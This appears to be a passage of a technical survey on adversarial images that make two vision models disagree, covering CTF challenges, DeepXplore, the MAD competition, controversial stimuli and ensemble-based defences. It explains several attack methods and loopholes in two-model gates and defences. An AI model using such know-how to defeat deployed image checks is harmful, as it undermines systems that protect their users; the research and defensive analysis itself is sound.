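Since so few attempts with mild noise were enough, the original picture may already have been close to passing, or may have passed unaltered. The player does not report what the detectors found in it. The code also treats a missed object as a class called "None" with zero confidence, so a picture passes whenever one detector finds nothing and the other detects an object with at least 40 percent confidence. azadin's script was stricter and accepted a picture only if both detectors found an object.

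Unlike azadin, this player tested the image only before saving it, even though saving cut off the fractional part of every pixel value. The saved image evidently still passed, but one closer to a limit might not have.

### Ordinary disagreement passes the second gate

The rules of the two challenges differ in almost every respect:

| Rule | "pwnies_please" | "Attack CNN?" |
|---|---|---|
| **Models the player had** | Standard network only | Both detectors |
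| **Labels** | Standard network wrong, robust network right | Any two different labels |
| **Closeness to an original** | Hash difference of at most 5 | No limit |
| **Confidence** | No condition | At least 0.4 apart |
| **Successes needed** | 50 | 1 |

"Attack CNN?" does not test for selective examples. The player chooses the picture, and the site has neither an original nor a correct label to check it against. An unaltered photograph passes if the detectors disagree strongly enough about it, even if both are wrong. In the local test, azadin's image met the label conditions of a stricter gate, with YOLOv8 as the reference and YOLOv10 as the target, but it was probably too distorted to meet a strict limit on how much it could differ from the original.

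The confidence rule excludes the most serious disagreements, in which both detectors are highly confident in different labels. If YOLOv8 detected a stop sign with a confidence of 0.95 and YOLOv10 detected a speed limit sign with a confidence of 0.90, the image would fail because the confidences are too close. For any image to pass, one of the detectors must have a confidence of 0.6 or less. In azadin's case, YOLOv10 had a confidence of only 0.34 in its wrong label.

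Reading each detector through a single box creates another way to pass. Consider a photograph with two real signs, and suppose the site uses each detector's most confident box:

| Detector | Stop | Speed Limit 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **YOLOv8** | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| **YOLOv10** | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Both detectors have found and correctly labelled both signs, but the site would still compare "Stop" at 0.95 with "Speed Limit 50" at 0.52, and the photograph would pass. To prevent this, a gate for detectors has to match boxes by position before it compares labels.

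### Other challenges from 2025 and 2026

Other recent challenges set stricter limits on how far the image could change but used only one model. *ai ctf 2025* describes "Fool the FashionNet!", in which players had to make a published clothing classifier mislabel a given image. They could change each pixel by at most 0.08, about 20 levels, and the result had to score at least 0.85 for structural similarity, a measure that gives 1 to identical images. *Project Holoswap* (2025) describes a PGD attack on another published network. At first, the hardest part was loading the network, because the organisers had supplied its structure and weights in separate files.

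*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contest, held at a research workshop, on vision-language models that answer questions about driving scenes. Contestants altered six camera images per scene and added text to the questions. They aimed to change the model's answers while keeping the images faithful to the originals, but they did not have to keep a second model's answers correct.

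A challenge called "dualflow", from April 2026, did use two models. It was part of the annual contest that the University of Maryland's cybersecurity club runs, as RET2FUTURE's *UMDCTF 2026* records. The models were normalising flows, networks that calculate how probable an image is under the data they learned from, without giving it a label. A write-up with the same title, *UMDCTF 2026*, lists four conditions for an altered version of a given 64 by 64 image:

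1. No pixel value changes by more than 0.08.
2. The natural logarithm of the probability density is at least 30 higher under one model than under the other.
3. The density under the first model stays above a fixed threshold.
4. A measure of how much the first model stretches the space around the image stays within a set range.

A difference of 30 in the logarithm means that the first model must assign the image a probability about ten trillion times as high as the second does. The third condition works like the requirement that a reference model stay correct, since it stops a player from making the image improbable under both models. The original image was about equally probable under both, so a player could not pass this gate by submitting it unaltered, as was possible in "Attack CNN?".

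The flag contained the words "gram schmidt", the name of a standard procedure for making vectors perpendicular. The organisers may therefore have intended players to take one model's gradient and remove the part that points along the other model's gradient, as an attacker can do with two classifiers. The player, however, reports following the gradient of the difference between the two log densities. The write-up gives conflicting figures for the largest change to any pixel. The step size implies about 0.0000034, but the final list of results gives 0.08.

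Recent write-ups need this kind of checking. In *ritsec 2026*, an organiser of another contest says that teams asked to explain their solutions sent many explanations plainly written by AI. Some teams had submitted flags that their AI tools had invented. Debono reports that AI systems now solve most Jeopardy challenges at the first attempt, so a correct flag no longer shows that a person worked out how to beat the gate.

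## Images that split models as a way of testing them

A tester normally needs the correct label for every image to find a classifier's mistakes, which means paying people to label thousands of photographs. Comparing two classifiers avoids most of this work. If an image has exactly one correct label and two models label it differently, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester can tell this without anyone looking at the image. The comparison doesn't reveal which model is wrong, or whether both are.

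Software engineers call this differential testing. They run the same input through several programs that should behave alike, such as compilers for the same language, and investigate any difference in output. The 2018 review *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* describes the method as a pseudo-oracle, a substitute for the reference that would supply the correct answers.

### DeepXplore

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, brought differential testing to neural networks. Their program starts from an unlabelled seed image that several networks all assign to the same class c. It picks one of these networks, j, at random and changes the image until j gives a different label from the others. Each step follows the gradient of

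J = Σ p_k(c) − λ₁·p_j(c) + λ₂·f_n(x), with the sum over all networks k other than j

Here p_k(c) is the probability that network k gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron (a single unit of a network) that no earlier test has activated. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three parts. With two networks and λ₂ = 0, this is the objective that DIVA later used against compressed copies, except that c is the label the networks agreed on, which nobody has checked.

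The last part of J raises neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Pei and colleagues modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. Code coverage doesn't measure how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. In the study, ten random inputs ran every line of code for all the networks but activated at most 34 percent of any network's neurons. They included neuron coverage because searching only for disagreement might keep finding the same fault.

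DeepXplore has no perturbation budget and allows three kinds of visible change. It can brighten or darken the whole picture evenly, alter one rectangle, or add small black rectangles that resemble dirt on a lens. In one case, a driving network steered left on a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the same scene was slightly darker.

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets, two of which contained files instead of images. For each network, they started from 2,000 seeds.

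| Dataset | Networks | Differences found |
|---|---|---|
| **MNIST digits** | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| **ImageNet** | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| **Driving scenes** | Three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| **PDF files** | Three malware detectors | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| **Android apps** | Three malware detectors | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

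The paper calls these results erroneous behaviours, but the table counts disagreements, and the researchers do not report checking them by hand. The network that changed its answer may not always be wrong. If all three networks mislabelled the seed, its new answer may be correct. Steering angles are also continuous, so two different angles can both be safe.

Very similar networks were harder to separate. Pei and colleagues trained variants of LeNet-1 and counted the steps DeepXplore needed to find the first disagreement. When the training sets differed by one image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. It needed 616 steps on average when they differed by 100 images, and 257 when they differed by 10,000. When the networks differed by one filter per layer, it needed only 70, perhaps because networks of different sizes cannot start from the same random weights.

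The disagreements also helped find mislabelled training data. In one experiment, the researchers trained two copies of LeNet-5, one on clean data and the other on data in which 30 percent of the 9s were labelled "1". They generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6 percent of the mislabelled images.

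Differential testing cannot find a mistake that all the models share. In *I Am Going MAD* (2020), Haotao Wang, Zhangyang Wang and colleagues report that two ImageNet networks, VGG16BN and ResNet34, gave the same wrong label to 3,149 (42 percent) of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, a collection of natural images that classifiers tend to get wrong. A tester comparing only these two networks would have missed those mistakes. Pei and colleagues had thought shared mistakes unlikely to matter because developers usually build and train their networks independently.

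### Doubts about neuron coverage

Neuron coverage had more influence than the rest of DeepXplore. According to *RobOT* (2021), most later methods for testing deep-learning systems relied on it or a variant. DeepHunter, for example, alters randomly chosen seeds and uses several coverage measures to guide the search.

One objection is that full coverage is too easy to reach. In Chinese seminar slides on automated testing of deep-learning systems, Yizhou Wang (2020) mentions an experiment in which 25 inputs activated every neuron, and concludes that coverage cannot represent everything a network might do. The slides are a weak source, but DeepXplore's own results are consistent with them. DeepXplore activated every neuron outside the fully connected layers in about seven seconds from nine MNIST seeds, and in about 45 seconds from 35 ImageNet seeds.

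A test set with full neuron coverage can miss faults. The ordinary test set of PDF files activated every neuron in the malware detectors, but DeepXplore still found hundreds of inputs on which the detectors disagreed.

Pei and colleagues tested whether the coverage term helps. In three runs on MNIST, it raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 percent. They argue that the remaining images were more diverse, citing a 7 to 30 percent rise in average distance from the seed. But this distance measures how much an image has changed, not how much the test images differ from each other. In these runs, the program could only brighten or darken the images, so a larger distance mostly means a larger change in brightness.

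Two digits of the same class shared 74 of about 84 activated neurons, while two digits of different classes shared 46, so neuron coverage reflects variety in the test images. This doesn't establish that a test set with higher coverage finds more mistakes. DeepGauge, a later set of criteria, is more demanding. One of its measures divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. A test set that meets these criteria exercises the network in finer detail, but a tester still needs separate evidence that it exposes more errors.

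### The maximum discrepancy competition

In the maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition, devised by Haotao Wang and colleagues, two classifiers are run on a large collection of unlabelled photographs, and people label only the images on which they differ most. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, a tiny sample of all possible photographs, and developers have reused it so often that they may have tuned their models to it. A much larger collection would be a better test, but labelling all of it would take too much work.

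The researchers measured the difference with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. The distance between two labels is the length of the path between them, and each link counts for half as much as a link one level higher. The labels "drake" and "American coot", both water birds, score 0.0037, while "fountain" and "church" score 0.0859. Sorting by this score puts the more serious disagreements at the top of the list.

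The competition involved eleven ImageNet classifiers and went as follows:

1. Collect 168,000 unlabelled photographs from Flickr, using 200 of ImageNet's classes as search terms.
2. Run all eleven classifiers on every photograph.
3. For each of the 55 pairs, keep the photographs on which both classifiers have at least 80 percent confidence in their labels.
4. Select the 30 with the greatest distance between the two labels, limiting how often the same predicted label can appear.
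5. Ask five graduate students in computer vision whether the photograph contains the first object, and whether it contains the second. The majority decides.

This required 1,650 labelled images, about 1 percent of the collection. A collection of ten million would have required no more.

One classifier was right and the other wrong on 53.5 percent of the selected images, and both were wrong on 13.6 percent. Both were right on the other 32.9 percent, because the photograph contained both objects, such as guacamole in a mortar. Disagreement therefore doesn't always mean that at least one classifier is wrong, and counting disagreements as errors without asking people, as in DeepXplore, may overcount errors.

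For each pair, the researchers divided one classifier's accuracy on the 30 images by the other's, then combined all the ratios into a single ranking. Six of the eleven classifiers are enough to show how it differed from the ranking by ordinary accuracy:

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Rank by accuracy | Rank in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WSL-ResNeXt101** | 85.4 | 1 | 2 |
| **EfficientNet-B7** | 84.5 | 2 | 1 |
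| **PNASNet-5-Large** | 82.7 | 3 | 7 |
| **ResNet101** | 77.4 | 9 | 10 |
| **VGG16BN** | 73.4 | 10 | 9 |
| **ResNet34** | 73.3 | 11 | 11 |

The two rankings mostly agree. Their rank correlation is 0.87 when calculated from the published ranks, though the paper gives 0.89. But VGG16BN finished above ResNet101 despite being four points less accurate on ImageNet, and PNASNet-5-Large fell four places.

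With only 30 images per pair, a change of one place in the ranking could easily be due to chance. Haotao Wang and colleagues found that the ranking hardly changed once they used more than 15 images per pair, but they were comparing subsets of the same 30 images, so some agreement was inevitable. They also point out that the competition ranks models only relative to each other and does not measure their absolute performance. It tests which model makes fewer confident, serious mistakes on hard photographs, not how often each is right.

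The images also show why the models failed. Some classifiers confidently predicted a snorkel in an underwater scene or a toaster next to toasted bread, though neither object was present. WSL-ResNeXt101 tended to label the object in the foreground and EfficientNet-B7 something in the background, a difference that an accuracy figure would not have revealed.

### Making a picture that two models dispute

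A search through a collection of photographs can find only disagreements about images already in it. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte instead generated images from random noise to test which neural networks recognise objects most as people do. They published the study, *Controversial Stimuli*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020.

A controversial stimulus is an image that two models confidently place in different classes. Suppose model A should detect a 7 and model B a 3. The score for an image is

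score = min( p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) )

Each model needs two conditions because Golan and colleagues gave every class its own probability, so that a model could detect several digits in an image, or none. If p_A(7) = 0.9, p_A(3) = 0.05, p_B(3) = 0.8 and p_B(7) = 0.3, the four terms are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7. The score is the lowest term, 0.7, just below the 0.75 that the researchers required. The image falls short because model B still gives too much probability to a 7.

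The program starts with random pixels and repeatedly changes them to raise the score. A plain minimum has the gradient of its smallest term only, so the researchers used a smooth substitute to which all four terms contribute:

−log Σ exp(−α·l_i)

The l_i are the raw scores behind the four probabilities. The program begins with α = 1, then continues from the same image with α = 10 and α = 100, so the smallest term increasingly dominates. If the final score is below 0.85, it restarts from new noise, up to five times. Some combinations of models and classes never reached 0.75.

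Starting the search from noise ensures that any recognisable shape in the finished image comes from the models. It also exposes gradient masking. If a model's gradients are useless, the search fails to produce a confident detection, and nobody mistakes that failure for robustness.

### Models, images and judges

The first experiment used nine MNIST models and the second used seven CIFAR-10 models. Most were discriminative models, which learn only to map images to labels. Generative models also learn what images of each class look like. ABS, the strongest generative model for digits, has a separate network for each digit and classifies an image as the digit whose network gives it the highest probability. The CIFAR-10 models included JEM-20, a hybrid that combines both kinds of training.

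For each pair of models, the program tried to make an image for all 90 ordered pairs of classes. The researchers kept 20 per pair of models, choosing those with the highest total score while using every class equally often. They added ordinary test images and showed the whole set to people recruited online:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs of models** | 36 | 21 |
| **Controversial images per person** | 720 | 420 |
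| **Ordinary images per person** | 100 | 60 |
| **People** | 30 | 60, in two groups |

Each person rated how likely each of the ten classes was to be present, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100 percent. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, and nobody received feedback. The researchers correlated each person's ratings with each model's probabilities, across all images and classes, and averaged the correlations over people. The two CIFAR-10 groups saw different images, and their results were almost identical.

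### Which models predicted people's answers

The table gives the results for digits. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's probabilities rose and fell exactly in line with people's ratings.

| MNIST model | Test error (%) | Ordinary images | Controversial images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small VGG** | 0.47 | 0.919 | 0.434 | 0.516 |
| **Small VGG, also trained on non-digits** | 0.59 | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.592 |
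| **Predictive coding network** | 0.42 | 0.921 | 0.490 | 0.567 |
| **Capsule network** | 0.24 | 0.921 | 0.439 | 0.541 |
| **Capsule network, reconstruction readout** | 0.29 | 0.912 | 0.566 | 0.643 |
| **Robust, L∞ training** | 1.47 | 0.890 | 0.459 | 0.538 |
| **Robust, L2 training** | 1.07 | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.623 |
| **Gaussian density estimate (generative)** | 3.21 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| **ABS (generative)** | 1.00 | 0.779 | 0.671 | 0.699 |

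The first seven models all scored between 0.887 and 0.921 on ordinary digits, but between 0.434 and 0.566 on the controversial images. The two capsule entries show the effect clearly because they use the same trained network. The first reads the label directly, while the second reconstructs the image as each digit in turn and picks the best match. They are almost equally accurate and predict people's answers to ordinary digits almost equally well, but the second matches people's answers much more closely on controversial images.

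A controversial image is one on which two models give incompatible answers, so any answer from a person is evidence against at least one of them. Ordinary images cannot be used to tell accurate models apart because the models agree on nearly all of them, and when they agree, a person's answer supports both or counts against both.

ABS came first overall but did worse than all the discriminative models on ordinary digits. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of images, and controversial images outnumbered ordinary ones by about seven to one.

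CIFAR-10 produced lower correlations:

| CIFAR-10 model | Test error (%) | Ordinary images | Controversial images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VGG-16, pretrained on ImageNet** | 4.37 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.302 |
| **Wide-ResNet** | 6.22 | 0.795 | 0.162 | 0.268 |
| **Predictive coding network** | 6.66 | 0.812 | 0.208 | 0.274 |
| **Robust, L∞ training** | 12.97 | 0.696 | 0.340 | 0.387 |
| **Robust, L2 training** | 18.38 | 0.622 | 0.337 | 0.373 |
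| **Gaussian density estimate (generative)** | 61.21 | 0.133 | 0.080 | 0.114 |
| **JEM-20 (hybrid)** | 9.71 | 0.827 | 0.351 | 0.434 |

JEM-20 predicted people's ratings best overall, but on controversial images alone its lead over the two robust models was not statistically significant. VGG-16, the most accurate classifier, was the best predictor on ordinary images and among the worst on controversial ones. In both experiments, the average of the other participants' ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

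When the researchers paired two standard discriminative networks, the resulting image usually looked meaningless to people, although one network confidently detected a 7 and the other a 3. Both were wrong, so an image like this would fail a two-model gate. When they paired a discriminative digit model with ABS, the image was almost always a recognisable digit that ABS labelled correctly and the discriminative model got wrong. Such an image meets both label conditions of a gate with ABS as the reference, but there is still no original photograph to measure the image's closeness to.

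### What the human experiments leave open

Golan and colleagues take the results as a sign that human vision may include generative processing. In an interview with Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, the team said more firmly that human vision combines a rapid discriminative guess with slower generative computation.

The best evidence for this is that JEM-20 scored 0.351 on controversial images, while Wide-ResNet, which has the same architecture, scored 0.162. But JEM-20 also adjusts each image's representation over 20 steps before classifying it, so the training objective is not the only difference. The Gaussian density estimate is also generative, and it came last on CIFAR-10. For MNIST, the researchers ruled out some other explanations. Giving the small VGG a separate network for each digit, as in ABS, did not make its answers more humanlike, and neither did using features learned from natural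 photographs.

Most of the images look nothing like photographs. A model that detects a cat in coloured noise differs from a person, but the difference may never matter for photographs, and the results do not show how often it would. Golan and colleagues defend the unnatural images as a severe test of what a model has learned, because a model can do well on familiar images for the wrong reasons, but they say natural images remain a necessary benchmark.

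The instructions may also have influenced the CIFAR-10 answers. In pilot runs, some people rated every class zero whenever an image looked unnatural. The researchers then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one class, asked them to rate anything they noticed at 25 percent or more, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. This discouraged people from answering that they saw nothing, which may have been true for many of the images.

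Both datasets have tiny images and only ten classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, covering every ordered pair of classes for two models would take 999,000 images, so the researchers suggest using a sample. They also tested only one trained copy of each model, so part of the difference between two designs may be due to the particular copies tested.

### Sentences and sounds

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues later applied the method to language in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*. They compared nine language models by generating pairs of sentences for which two models assigned the higher probability to different sentences. The method is harder to apply to language than to images because words are discrete and can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can.

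*Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (Skrill, 2025) uses brain scans to compare models of hearing. Standard and adversarially robust models gave nearly identical predictions of how the brain responds to natural sounds, so those responses could not show which kind of model was closer to the brain. A scan measures hundreds or thousands of responses at once, too many to design a separate sound that splits the models on each one. Skrill's method instead synthesises sounds on which the models' predictions differ across a whole sensory system.

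## Defences that compare two models

Testers use disagreement between models to find mistakes, and a deployed system can use it to reject suspicious images. The two ways of doing this fail on opposite kinds of image.

An agreement check runs both models on every image and accepts the image only if the labels match, so nobody has to know the correct label. In a reference check, someone runs a suspect image through the reference model alone and checks whether the model labels it correctly. An engineer does this when using the original network to investigate a compressed copy's failure.

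| Outcome | Agreement check | Reference check |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | Accepts | Finds no fault |
| **Only the target wrong** | Rejects | Misses the attack |
| **Only the reference wrong** | Rejects | Reports a fault that the target did not make |
| **Both wrong, same label** | Misses the attack | Finds the fault |
| **Both wrong, different labels** | Rejects | Finds the fault |

Together the two checks would catch every attack in the table, but a reference check needs a person or some other source of the correct label. A live system usually has neither, which leaves the agreement check. To pass it, the attacker needs an image for which

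target(x') = reference(x') ≠ y

distance(x, x') ≤ ε

At the two-model gate, the attacker must keep the reference correct. Here the attacker must fool it too, and with the same wrong label.

### The price of fooling both models

Two linear classifiers show how much protection a second model can add. Suppose an image has the same margin m under both, and θ is the angle between their weight vectors. The shortest perturbation that crosses both boundaries runs midway between the two direct attacks, and its length is

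m / cos(θ/2)

If the angle θ between the two models' weight vectors has cosθ = 0.8, an attack that fools both models is only 5 percent longer than an attack on one. If the vectors are perpendicular, so that an attack on one model has no effect on the other, it is 41 percent longer. The length grows without limit only as the vectors approach opposite directions. Models with unrelated weaknesses therefore offer good protection from an attacker who knows one of them, but much less from an attacker who knows both.

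Liu and colleagues developed an attack on several networks at once, known as an ensemble attack. For a chosen wrong label t, it minimises

−ln( Σ α_i·p_i(t) ) + λ·distance(x, x')

where p_i(t) is the probability that network i gives to t, and the weights α_i add up to 1. They attacked four of their five ImageNet networks together and tested the images on the fifth. In the untargeted version, the fifth network stayed correct on at most 6 percent of images, although the changes were smaller than in their attacks on single networks. An agreement check could still catch some of these images, because the networks may have given different wrong labels.

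The targeted results are more useful for judging an agreement check. The table gives the percentage of images that received the chosen wrong label.

| Network left out of the attack | That network | The four attacked networks |
|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-152** | 38 | 70–97 |
| **ResNet-101** | 43 | 69–98 |
| **ResNet-50** | 46 | 77–99 |
| **VGG-16** | 24 | 63–78 |
| **GoogLeNet** | 11 | 83–99 |

When the attack used one network instead of four, no other network gave the chosen label to more than 4 percent of images.

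In the last row, ResNet-152 gave the chosen label to 90 percent of images, and VGG-16 gave it to 99 percent. An agreement check between those two would have accepted at least 89 percent of the attacks. A check that paired ResNet-152 with a hidden ResNet-50 would have accepted between 30 and 46 percent with the chosen label. These perturbations were large, however, with a root-mean-square size of about 30 levels out of 255.

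The objective is also poorly suited to attacking a defence that checks whether two networks agree, because it averages their probabilities before taking the logarithm. If one network gives t a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.02, the average is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss is the same if both networks give 0.5, so the objective does not favour images that move both networks towards t over images that move only one. Adding the networks' separate losses works better for an attacker who must fool both, because the total is 3.93 in the uneven case and 1.39 in the even one.

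Later ensemble attacks transferred better to defended models. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports that images made on four ordinary networks fooled eight defences 82 percent of the time on average. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports an average success rate above 98.6 percent, but this appears to include the four networks used to make the images. Even if those four were fooled every time, the other three networks in the average must have been fooled at least 96.7 percent of the time on average. Both papers count any wrong label as a success, so neither figure measures how often the images would pass a check that two models give the same label.

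### Combined defences and informed attackers

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examines whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. It distinguishes a static attacker, who does not know about the defence, from an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around it. The chosen defences had done well against static attackers.

Feature squeezing checks whether a single classifier gives similar outputs for different versions of an image. It classifies the original, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, then rejects the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. An adaptive attack on this defence followed the gradients for the original and smoothed versions together. It could not get a gradient through the colour reduction, so it tested whether each candidate image passed the complete check.

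Another defence had 21 classifiers vote on the digit in an image and measured confidence by the share of votes for the winning label. One classifier covered all ten digits, and the other 20 were specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. The subsets came in complementary pairs, so exactly ten specialists could vote for any digit. If all ten and the general classifier agreed, the system accepted the label with full confidence. Otherwise it followed the majority, and low confidence could mark the image as adversarial. To attack this defence, He and colleagues chose a wrong digit at random and sought a unanimous vote for it by adding up the losses of the 11 classifiers that could vote for that digit.

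The last combination joined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately, and rejected an image if any of them raised an alarm. All the attacks succeeded on every image tested, from samples of up to 100. The defences did force the attacker to make larger changes, measured here as Euclidean distance on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Defence | Images | Undefended | Defended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
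| **Feature squeezing** | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 | 3.4 |
| **Feature squeezing** | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 | 2.8 |
| **Vote of specialists** | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 | 1.8 |
| **Three detectors** | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 1.6 |

(The undefended figure for the specialists seems to come from an untargeted attack, so part of that increase may be the cost of aiming for one particular digit.)

Eleven classifiers with perpendicular weight vectors would have raised the distance by a factor of √11, or about 3.3. The distance rose by a factor of 1.8, which suggests that the specialists shared many weaknesses, although a linear formula is only a rough guide to deep networks. The three detectors also shared weaknesses, since images made to evade one of them evaded another 18 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the pair.

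He and colleagues call all these distortions small. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where a distortion of 0.601 spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than 3 levels out of 255. On MNIST, a distortion of 4.76 spread the same way changes each pixel by about 43 levels, which a person could probably see. A combined check might therefore stop an attacker limited to small changes, even though it failed against one who could make larger ones.

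The CIFAR-10 images that evaded feature squeezing had a lower average disagreement score (0.168) than unaltered images (0.225). A threshold low enough to reject the average adversarial image would also have rejected the average unaltered image.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports a similar result for a defence that compares a classifier's scores on an image with its scores on noisy copies. The defence's developers claimed it detected 71.4 percent of attacks at a budget of 8/255. The paper's attack produced images whose scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class and changed little when noise was added. It fooled the classifier every time, and the defence detected none of the images.

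The same paper examines two defences that combine deliberately different networks. In one, each network learned a different task, and their outputs formed a code that identified the class. The defence had reportedly kept 57 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. But it took logarithms in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable. An attack that bypassed those steps and tried every wrong label five times reduced accuracy to below 5 percent.

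The other defence, EMPIR, took a majority vote among a full-precision network and two networks with 2- to 4-bit weights and activations. PGD on the average of their probabilities reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5 percent at the same budget, so at least two of the three networks were wrong on almost every image. DIVA can make a network and its low-precision copy disagree, but an attacker who has all the weights can also fool networks of different precision with the same image.

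Neither result tests a strict agreement check, because a majority vote can fail while one network still disagrees. *On Adaptive Attacks* includes a related exercise for readers, which is to determine whether the code-based defence would be more robust if it rejected every image for which any part of the code was inconsistent. The paper predicts that this would reduce accuracy but leaves the effect on robustness open.

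*ATHENA* (2020) is more optimistic about weak defences. It argues that two or three are too few, and combines many classifiers, each trained on images transformed in a different way. Adding models gives the attacker more conditions to meet, though the specialists show that 11 voting models can be easier to fool than their number suggests.

### Training models to fail differently

A defender can train two models to have different weaknesses. An early method pushed the input gradients of two networks to point in opposite directions, which in the linear example is the only arrangement that makes a joint attack impossible. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) calls this method unreliable for high-dimensional data and hard to extend beyond two networks. Extending it is hard partly because three vectors can't all be opposite to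 one another, and the furthest apart they can all be is 120 degrees.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, changed the networks' predictions instead of their gradients. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), leaves the probability of the correct class out of the comparison and rewards networks for spreading the rest over different wrong classes. For two networks, the diversity score is

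1 − cos²φ

where φ is the angle between their lists of wrong-class probabilities. Suppose both networks recognise a cat. If one gives 0.08 to "dog" and 0.02 to "horse", and the other does the reverse, the score is 0.78. Identical lists would score 0, and lists with no wrong class in common would score 1.

The diversity score can't work alone, because ordinary training drives all the wrong-class probabilities towards zero. ADP therefore also rewards entropy, which keeps the averaged prediction from becoming too certain. ADP suits an agreement check because networks with different second-ranked classes might make different mistakes. But it shapes predictions on ordinary training images, and its objective doesn't directly control how those predictions change under attack.

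In the original test, an ADP ensemble of three small ResNets kept 48.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 0.01, about 2.5 levels out of 255. Without ADP, the figure was 23.4 percent. The attack took only ten steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports what happened to the same trained networks as the attack improved:

| Attack, each building on the last | Accuracy left (%) |
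|---|---|
| **PGD, original settings** | 48 |
| **Steps three times as large** | 26 |
| **50 steps** | 20 |
| **250 steps** | 10 |
| **Three attempts per image** | 7 |
| **A different attack on the remaining images** | 5 |
| **That attack repeated** | 0 |

The final attack starts from a badly distorted image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. Increasing only the number and size of the steps in an earlier attack had already removed most of ADP's apparent robustness.

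These attacks only had to fool the ensemble's average prediction, which is possible without all three networks choosing the same wrong label. Pang and colleagues tried the diversity score as a detector, and it separated ordinary images from strong standard attacks. But those attacks were not designed to produce a normal score. Feature squeezing had also looked effective until He and colleagues made its score part of the attack.

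*DVERGE* (2020) trains each network on images that exploit the others' weaknesses. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) gives the loss that network i minimises in practice:

Σ CE( f_i(x̃_j), y_s ), summed over the other networks j

CE is cross-entropy. The method makes x̃_j by altering a photograph with label y_s, such as a ship, so that its features inside network j resemble those of a different photograph, such as a dog. Network i is trained to still classify the altered photograph as a ship. The loss therefore penalises a network for sharing another network's fragile features, in Ilyas and colleagues' sense of the term.

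The altered ship image is a selective example if it fools network j but network i classifies it correctly. DVERGE in effect trains networks to make selective examples more common. This helps an agreement check, which rejects them, but it would make a reference check worse and a two-model gate easier to pass.

*TRS* (2021) adds a penalty, averaged over all pairs of networks, to the usual classification loss. The penalty encourages diverse gradients and smooth models. Two gradients can be perpendicular at the original image but line up a short distance away, and smoothness makes the angle at the image a better guide to the angle elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Even with perpendicular gradients, fooling two linear models together would require a perturbation only 41 percent larger than fooling one.

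*On Adaptive Attacks* appeared before DVERGE and TRS, so ADP's failure does not settle whether they work. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues doesn't settle it either, because it tests five defences, including adversarial training and methods that clean the image before classifying it, but no ensemble trained for diversity. The benchmark still shows why a defender should test diversity with strong attacks. HGD, one of the cleaning defences, misclassified 5.9 percent of images from the plain iterated attack on ResNet-50, but 73.6 percent of those from GRA.

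*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that robust training can make two models' weaknesses more alike, which suggests that the models still need to be diverse even if both are robust. In Mamede and colleagues' deepfake experiments, shared pretraining increased transfer under both attacks. The second model should therefore probably differ from the first in pretraining as well as architecture.

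### Ordinary images that the check rejects

An agreement check also rejects unaltered images on which the models disagree. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks and found that exactly one was right on 10.4 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The check would reject all of these, along with any to which the networks gave different wrong labels. It would accept the 73.1 percent that both got right, and any of the remaining 16.5 percent to which both gave the same wrong label.

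If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one image in 1,000 is an attack and the check catches every one. Among 100,000 images, it would catch 100 attacks and reject at least 10,390 ordinary photographs, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be real. More accurate models on an easier task would reject fewer ordinary photographs. Still, a defender who sends every rejected image to a person needs to know first what share of alarms will be real.

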